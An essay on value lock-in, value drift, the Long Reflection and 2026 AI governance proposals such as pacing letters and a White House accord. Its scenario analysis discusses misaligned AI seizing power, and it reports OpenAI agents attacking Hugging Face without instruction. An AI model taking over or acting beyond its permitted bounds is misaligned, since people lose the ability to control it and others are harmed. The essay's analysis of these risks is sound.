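If Europe's rulers had been able to make the values of 1700 permanent, and had done so, blasphemy might still be a capital crime, and nobody could have started the campaign against the slave trade. In 1697, Scotland hanged a twenty-year-old student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy. European ships were taking tens of thousands of Africans a year into slavery, and few Europeans objected. Even John Locke, who argued for religious toleration in 1689, excluded atheists from it.

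In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a July 2026 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one reader suggests tying humanity to the values of 2026 to guard against a future that nearly everyone alive now would hate. But the same reader points out that earlier civilisations would probably have used such a safeguard to keep wives obedient to their husbands.

It is harder to know what foragers valued twelve thousand years ago. Many foraging peoples studied by anthropologists share meat widely and mock anyone who tries to give orders, so fixing forager values might have spared the world kings and slavery. But the effect would depend on exactly what the foragers fixed. If they fixed a mother's wish for her children to survive, mothers would favour vaccines if somebody invented them, but nobody could invent them under a rule that everyone must live as their ancestors did.

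These verdicts are less informative than they look because they come from people with modern values. If values had changed at random since 1700, people today would still see the change as an improvement, because they would judge it by the values they ended up with. A better test is whether people in 1700 could have reached later values by learning new facts or by reasoning from what they already believed. Abolition does fairly well. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, objected to slavery in 1688 by appealing to the golden rule, which nearly all Christians accepted. A century later, British campaigners changed minds with a diagram of how tightly a slave ship packed its captives. Many slave owners knew both the rule and the facts, though, so argument alone can't explain abolition.

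Fixing the values of 1700 would therefore have been a mistake even by some of the standards of 1700, but the people making it wouldn't have known. People today can't rule out making a similar mistake, and their treatment of farm animals is an obvious candidate.

### Is choosing good in itself?

How good a future is and how freely people chose it are separate questions, as Garfinkel told a commenter who had conflated them. Governments chose to eradicate smallpox, and the result was good. If someone had chosen to keep the world permanently as it was in 1700, the result would have been bad. Nobody chose the modern world as a whole, but few people would trade modern medicine for what their ancestors had.

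Still, a future might be better partly because people chose it. In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described three reasons to value having a choice. The first is that you often know best what you will like, which is why diners order their own food. But someone who doesn't know the cuisine may do better to let a friend order, and a generation choosing for the next thousand years knows even less about its options. The second reason is that some things get their meaning from who chose them. If you let a stranger pick your wife's anniversary present, it means less even if she likes it more. The third is that when other people make a decision for you that adults normally make for themselves, they imply that you aren't competent to make it.

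The reasons about meaning and competence are weak grounds for taking control of history, even though they apply however the future turns out. When competition shapes the future, nobody is treating humanity as incompetent. And a choice people make today doesn't express the wishes of their great-grandchildren, who would have to live with it. If choosing matters in itself, it matters for later generations too, and that is at least as strong a reason to avoid lock-in as it is to take control.

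### How far would values drift?

If nobody fixes values in place, they will go on changing. The same commenter under Garfinkel's note doubted that human values would drift arbitrarily far without further technological development, and suggested that on some absolute scale the values of people 150,000 years ago, people today and even Hanson's ems are not all that different. Garfinkel agreed that values wouldn't drift arbitrarily far. He thinks human biology creates very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard limits, and that AI systems needn't share those biases.

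A toy model shows why this matters. Suppose a society's values take a random step each generation, typically of one unit. If nothing holds them back, their typical distance from where they started, in units, is the square root of the number of generations. Now suppose that before each step, biology pulls them a tenth of the way back towards a fixed centre, which is also where they started.

| Generations | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with the pull |
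|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 500 (roughly the time since farming began) | 22 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 |

Even a modest pull back soon stops values from moving further away, however long they keep changing. If AI systems without this pull replaced people as the main decision-makers, values could begin to drift without limit.

The model leaves out technology, which can move the centre. Farmers had the same biology as foragers, but farming led to a world that, as Garfinkel noted, foragers would not have endorsed. The commenter accepted that value drift hadn't driven long-run change in the past, but expected it to in future, as people gain more power to shape their surroundings to their liking.

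An absolute scale is also less reassuring than it sounds. A slave owner and an abolitionist may be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, but the difference between them was enormous for anyone who was enslaved.

### Hanson and Christiano

Robin Hanson thinks value drift is no special reason to worry about AI. In a 2018 blog post, *On Value Drift*, he expects machines to outcompete people for jobs but doesn't see how that makes value drift much worse. Human culture is already flexible enough that he sees no obvious limit to what people might come to value. Genetic engineering will widen the range, and ems (emulated human brains) would inherit the same flexibility. Other AI systems could in principle have any values, but in the shorter run he expects them to take on roles similar to those of people.

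Hanson grants that AI may speed up change, which can matter to some people. If AI packed a thousand years of ordinary change into fifty, someone who cares about the next century would see the world become much stranger in that time. Someone who cares only about the next five years would see less of this, and someone who cares equally about all of time would have expected the change to come anyway. Hanson suggests that altruists should let their concern for the future fade with the amount of change instead of the number of years, in which case speed alone would make no difference.

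*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on why superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Hanson thinks this reasoning would also count against almost any descendants who change enough, including human ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, he says he doesn't think AI is likely to destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

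Hanson is concerned about drift in general. His home page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists cultural drift as a recent focus of his work and describes it as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. He objects that people who worry about changing values single out AI.

Garfinkel rejected the main claim of Hanson's 2018 post. He said AI is a natural focus for anyone who worries that future agents will have very different and bad values, because it needn't have human biases. Paul Christiano also disagreed with Hanson. In a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, he argued against the idea that people should be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose to do. An AI system might be able to suffer, and so deserve kindness, without wanting anything that would make it a good successor to humanity. People who sympathise with a machine can easily confuse deserving kindness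 with being a good successor.

More drift in values isn't acceptable just because values have always drifted. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, points out that earlier people would not have endorsed the drift that followed them. It also acknowledges that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many human traits even in the distant future. If he is right, the pull in the toy model weakens but doesn't disappear. So the dispute is largely about how human-like AI will be, and Hanson's case is stronger for ems, which are copies of human minds, than for AI in general.

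### Would competition do worse?

An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition. Assadi says it might even be worth choosing, although hardly anyone would have chosen it. But he thinks it could still be an existential catastrophe, because competition could permanently destroy much of humanity's potential. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, coined the term "value erosion" for this danger. Even a future with more good than bad can suffer from value erosion if it falls far short of what was possible.

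Assadi gives the example of digital minds that compete for work. Over many generations of copying, they might lose any trait that doesn't help them do their jobs. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they lose consciousness, leaving a busy and inventive economy with nobody in it to enjoy anything. In another scenario, civilisation spreads through space, and those who use resources only to copy themselves and claim more territory gradually outcompete everyone else.

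His general argument is that the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one, and that what wins in competition is not always good. Winning and being good are probably related, since the present world contains many good things and competition produced much of it, but it would be strange if they matched perfectly.

This argument doesn't show that people would choose a better future than competition would produce. Suppose there are a thousand possible futures whose goodness follows a bell curve, and competition brings about the one with the greatest competitive advantage. If the correlation between advantage and goodness is 0.3, that future will on average be about 1 standard deviation better than a typical one. Perfect judges would pick the best of the thousand, which would be about 3.2 standard deviations better. If people's preferences have a correlation of 0.6 with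 goodness, the future they choose will average about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, but if the correlation is only 0.2, it will average about 0.65, which is worse than the result of competition.

In this model, Garfinkel's proviso is true only if people's judgment is a better guide to what is good than competitive advantage is. It probably is for people who understand the options and care about everyone affected, since they are at least trying to choose well. It might not be for a dictator, or for a generation that knew as little about the consequences of its choices as the first farmers did.

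### The dangers of prevention

An evolutionary future may be hard to stop, even if it would be worse than one people chose. Assadi suggests measuring the tractability of value erosion as its probability if nobody tries to prevent it minus its probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. If those probabilities were 30% and 28%, for example, that effort would reduce the risk by only two percentage points.

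He suspects that the benefit is low compared with what people could achieve against more sudden dangers. The more someone believes that competition rather than decisions shapes history, the less they should expect from a decision to stop competition. This is a good reason for modesty, but even if the belief is true of the past, it could stop being true once people have better tools for coordinating.

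Success could also be dangerous, because a world government, which is one way to stop competition, could become a global tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no direct evidence of a better way to live. Stagnation might make it more secure, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

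A world government that began well might also get worse with age. Hanson points out that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all tend to rot. When a firm rots, competitors usually take its customers, but a world government would have no competitors. Assadi therefore thinks that agreements between states may be more promising than a single government, and that anyone trying to prevent value erosion should check what other outcomes their efforts make more likely.

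### Time to think

Ord and MacAskill would instead reduce the danger of choosing badly by putting off the choice. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It should then work out what it truly wants, in what he calls the Long Reflection, before it does anything bold and irreversible. Ord has suggested spending centuries or more on this, and MacAskill has talked of perhaps a million years.

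In an interview excerpt in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill says he would like people with different values to find a goal they can all support. Assadi describes several ways this could happen. Many moral disagreements may really be about facts, so a socialist and a conservative might agree on more if they knew which policies worked. There may be moral truths that people can discover, much as they discover the laws of physics. Even if there aren't, people might reach similar conclusions if each thought carefully enough about their own values.

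Commenters on Dai's essay give reasons to doubt the last of these. The ideas people encounter first affect what they think of later ones, so people who reflect in slightly different ways could end up disagreeing strongly. People also have little evidence about what they would value in unfamiliar conditions. One commenter imagines a student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years and then finds she hates the work. She can change careers, but if a civilisation rebuilt the universe around a mistaken idea of happiness, there might be nobody left who could regret it.

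Dai thinks that time alone won't be enough, because people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. Until humanity has fixed these flaws, he wants it to preserve the conditions in which it has somehow made moral progress. Ord replied that he saw this as part of the same project. He is encouraged that moral ideas improved dramatically over the past three thousand years, even though few people had the freedom to think about such questions.

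Another reader was less impressed by that record. A nobleman in 1526 had more use for slaves than a rich person in 2026, who has machines and paid staff to do the work. If people became kinder mainly because kindness came to require less sacrifice, more reflection won't necessarily make them better, and they could become worse again if they became poor. The history of abolition suggests that this is too cynical, since Britain made large sacrifices to suppress the slave trade. But the argument is still a reason not to extrapolate three thousand years of progress with much confidence.

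### Who would hold the world still?

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that waiting would require global control. Many small local choices can add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. He thinks it would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world of debate and might come to see it as ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might never end.

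Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the difficulty begins even earlier. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to create either is the kind of momentous question that people were supposed to settle by reflecting.

Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man. According to Ord, neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They want people to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, while ordinary politics, philosophy and religion carry on. Ord also guesses that security would need only the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints, in a passage from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*.

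This answers much of Hanson's complaint, but a narrow ban would still have to last a very long time. If a ban on superintelligence had a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the annual risk of failure would have to be about 1 in 9,500. No arms control treaty has shown anything close to that reliability. How intrusive the ban would have to be depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. If it needed huge data centres, inspectors could monitor those, but if a few people could eventually build it on ordinary computers, enforcing the ban would require watching nearly everyone.

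*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the reflection sounds rather dystopian but argues that extinction or unrestrained competition between ems would be worse. Hanson replied in the comments that he would prefer an unconstrained Age of Em to an eternal reflection, and that it would probably contain more of what he values than the present world does. He also had little confidence that any limits people imposed on the ems after reflecting would improve matters. Another commenter argued that if AI transforms the world within a century or two, a longer reflection may reach its conclusions too late for them to matter. Ord's proposal avoids this problem only if people delay superintelligence before they have had time to reflect on whether they should.

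## Do these concerns depend on AI systems being misaligned?

Ord wants people to delay superintelligence until they know what they want from the future. Many AI researchers have a more immediate reason for delay, which is that nobody knows how to make sure such a system would do what its developers intend. Garfinkel thinks people might not control the future even after researchers solve that problem. He claims that all three of his outcomes are conceivable if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend.

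Garfinkel claims that people could lose out even if AI systems are aligned, which would mean that alignment isn't enough to protect them. He doesn't deny that misalignment alone could make people lose out. His claim is only about what could happen, so one believable example of each outcome would establish it, even if the example was unlikely.

The claim depends on whose intentions a system must serve to count as aligned. A system that helps a general seize power is aligned with the general. If "aligned" meant serving the good of humanity as a whole, the same system would be misaligned, and almost every AI disaster would involve misalignment. But that definition would turn every political problem, including the question of who decides what is good for humanity, into an alignment problem, whereas Garfinkel's narrower definition keeps the two separate.

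### Five scenarios

The table shows whether each version of the worry would come true in five scenarios. An asterisk marks a verdict that turns on wording.

| Scenario | Influence version | Preference version | Missed-chance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI seizes power | Yes, if anyone survives* | Probably, if anyone survives* | Yes, unless people regain control |
| Obedient AI helps a small group seize power | No* | Probably, for most people | Depends who counts as "humanity"* |
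| People gradually hand decisions to AI that follows instructions | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |
| A benevolent AI governs contented people | Yes over the world, perhaps not over their own lives* | No, unless they want to govern themselves | Depends whether people chose it* |
| Aligned AI serves rivals who keep competing | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, unless they agree later |

Read literally, the influence and preference versions don't cover extinction, because if misaligned AI killed everyone, there would be no powerful individuals to lack influence and no future people to be dissatisfied. This is a minor objection, since Garfinkel offered these versions for discussions that go beyond sudden catastrophes. If people survived, the AI's owners would lose their influence along with everyone else. People's preferences would probably go unmet too, since the system would pursue different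 goals, though it might keep people happy or change what they wanted.

If a small group used obedient AI to seize power, its members would have enormous influence, so the influence version is false as worded. Whether most people's preferences were satisfied would depend on how generous the rulers were. If the rulers locked in their own goals, some humans would have taken control of the future, but humanity as a whole would have missed its chance to do so.

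In the gradual scenario, owners and officials might become figureheads, or they might ask their AI systems to warn them before that happens. People could also be much richer for a while. The case that humanity would miss its chance is stronger, because people who are no longer needed would find it harder to push governments to reach an agreement.

One could object that the AI in this scenario isn't aligned. A manager who asks for higher profits gets them, but he never asked to become unable to run his company. If he would have refused the help had he known this would happen, the system has arguably ignored part of what he intended. So under a demanding enough definition of alignment, some gradual losses of control do depend on misalignment. But even a system that warned him honestly couldn't stop his rivals from handing more control to AI.

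The benevolent AI could be aligned or misaligned. People might build it and knowingly give it power, in which case they have used their chance to choose their future. It might instead take over uninvited and happen to govern well. People would then have missed that chance, but this would be bad only if they would have chosen something better.

The clearest case of a missed chance without misalignment is a rivalry between governments that all have aligned AI. Each government's systems do what it asks, but the governments still fail to agree, as happened with the Baruch Plan. Their leaders would probably have as much influence as leaders usually have under competition. Better engineering might even make agreement harder. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that controls a highly capable AI threatens its rivals' survival, just as a state that loses control of one does. They expect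 rivals to threaten sabotage in either case, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Such threats might stop any one state from dominating the others, but they wouldn't help the states choose a future together.

Garfinkel is therefore right about the preference and missed-chance versions. His claim is weaker for the influence version, because an obedient system normally leaves at least the people it obeys with influence. For that version to happen without misalignment, those people would have to lose their power gradually or give it up on purpose. Both are conceivable, which is all he claimed. But anyone worried mainly that even the most powerful people will lose their influence has good reason to focus on misalignment.

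### Who controls the people who control AI?

In an episode of the television series *Love, Death & Robots*, a superintelligent yogurt gives the American government advice that it knows the government will fail to follow, then takes power in return for fixing the resulting crisis. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the yogurt could stand for the people who gain power from AI, rather than for AI itself, as most viewers would assume. He thinks that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

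Carvalho describes how such an elite could emerge in the United States. The government wants economic growth and fears falling behind China, so it exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It also funds them, shields them from competitors and guards their secrets. State support lets them raise money cheaply and buy up chip makers and energy suppliers. Other firms reorganise their work around AI and cut their staff. The AI companies can then raise prices and take much of those firms' profit. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more of them need welfare payments. The government then depends on taxing the AI companies, which gain a say in how it spends the money.

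AI companies could also punish opponents by cutting off their access to the best models, or by secretly giving them worse ones. A customer given a worse model might never be able to prove it. Her AI agent would seem misaligned to her, but it would be doing what its developer intended.

Carvalho thinks nobody would have to plan this, because power would accumulate mostly through a series of short-sighted adaptations, perhaps made with good intentions. He presents it as a worst case, and many steps would have to go wrong for it to happen. It also depends on advanced AI remaining expensive to build. He thought the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, had made cheap AI much more likely, which would weaken the leading companies' hold on the market. But he doesn't think cheap AI would remove the danger entirely, since elites could still stop needing other people's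 work.

The early part of his story is easier to believe. Whittlestone and Clarke, who list concentration of power separately from losing control to AI, describe a loop that was already under way in 2022. The companies with the most customers have the most data, computing power and research talent, which helps them build better products and attract more customers.

Carvalho's main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions. More obedient AI wouldn't help much, and it could make things worse, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders that an obedient AI would carry out. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and a ruler might control that decision as well.

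### Why alignment still matters

Misaligned AI could still be the worst of these dangers. A misaligned takeover is the only one of the five scenarios in which all three versions would probably come true at once, if anyone survived. It might also be permanent, because people couldn't outlive the system or appeal to feelings it didn't have. But control could also be lost permanently without misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and the AI in that case would be working for the regime.

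Reliable AI may also be necessary for some kinds of coordination. Rival governments could use an AI negotiator or inspector only if all of them trusted it. One that secretly favoured one side or had its own goals would be worse than none. Governments therefore need aligned systems and a way to check that they are aligned. AI could also help with coordination in ways that require less trust. Whittlestone and Clarke mention better translation and tools that help groups learn about a problem together.

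Coordination in turn helps alignment. Whittlestone and Clarke note that the more AI developers see themselves as in a race, the more reason they have to underinvest in safety. An agreement that slowed the race could therefore reduce the risk of misalignment even without a technical breakthrough.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI takes over. If it doesn't, there is a 30% chance that people lose out anyway, through dictatorship or unrestrained competition. The total risk is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, or 44%.

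| What people achieve | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| They eliminate the risk of misalignment | 30% |
| They eliminate the political risk | 20% |
| They halve the risk of misalignment | 37% |
| They halve the political risk | 32% |
| They halve both | 23.5% |

Eliminating the 20% risk of misalignment lowers the total risk by only 14 percentage points, because in some of the cases where misalignment is prevented, people still lose out for political reasons. If the political risk were 80%, eliminating misalignment would lower the total by only four points. So alignment research is worth more when the politics is likely to go well. The example assumes that reducing one risk leaves the other unchanged, which is probably false if racing makes developers careless.

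Garfinkel advised people to expect somewhat less from alignment research, and perhaps more from work on coordination, if they had assumed that alignment was close to sufficient. This doesn't mean that anyone should do less alignment research, and people who already expected the politics to be difficult have no reason to change their minds.

Priorities also depend on how much difference extra work would make. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, with "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and whose attempted solutions can cause new difficulties. Getting current AI systems to follow instructions is tame by their standards, while getting countries to stop dangerous AI from spreading is wicked. They conclude that managing AI risk isn't mainly a technical problem. They may be right, but an important problem can still be a poor choice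 for the next researcher if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

### Slowing down together

The best-known proposals of 2026 are mostly about slowing AI development or making it safer. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories say the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development (Fortune, 2026). They want the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools, because society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly supports the request and stresses that it doesn't call for a slowdown now.

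Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), explains that each company thinks slowing down alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. If a company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival stops for a year, it ends up six months behind, and the frontier is delayed by only six months. Governments can already hold back particular products. Fortune notes that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. But restricting what American companies release is much easier than slowing research everywhere.

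The letter addresses the missed-chance version most directly, because its signatories want to give governments an ability to coordinate that they have never had. But it covers only the speed of AI development. Slowing development would give people more time to discuss where it should lead, but they would still have to agree on a direction and get whoever controls development to follow it.

In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordinated efforts like this were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

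Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down in his own September proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process that could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

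He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His main concern is therefore misaligned AI, though his plan relies on coordination to deal with it. He also wants more time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI.

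But Amodei doesn't want to end the rivalry between countries. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he supports keeping advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind, much as the Soviet Union had little reason to give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs.

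### The White House accord and after

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the controls work, and to have a board committee oversee everything. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard), but the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal).

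The accord is mainly about keeping control of AI systems, for example by preventing models from hacking into computers in unintended ways. It could make a misaligned takeover less likely, which matters for all three versions. But it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and it does little about rivalry between countries. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but its stated purpose is to keep America ahead of the rest of the world.

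By November there had been some progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These are early steps towards checking what companies do and sharing information about accidents, but they don't commit either country to slowing down. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so that one is possible if both sides later want it.

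Amodei now also wants legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks a leading company can also get its rivals to adopt better safety practices. Both effects are probably real, and nobody has shown which is larger.

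These proposals do much less to stop a small group from using obedient AI to seize power. Embedded evaluators might catch an executive secretly training a system to serve him, and an auditor might ask who can override the controls. But a company could pass every safety test and still gain the kind of power Carvalho describes, by buying its suppliers and making governments depend on it for revenue. Preventing that would require competition law and limits on what governments may do with AI.
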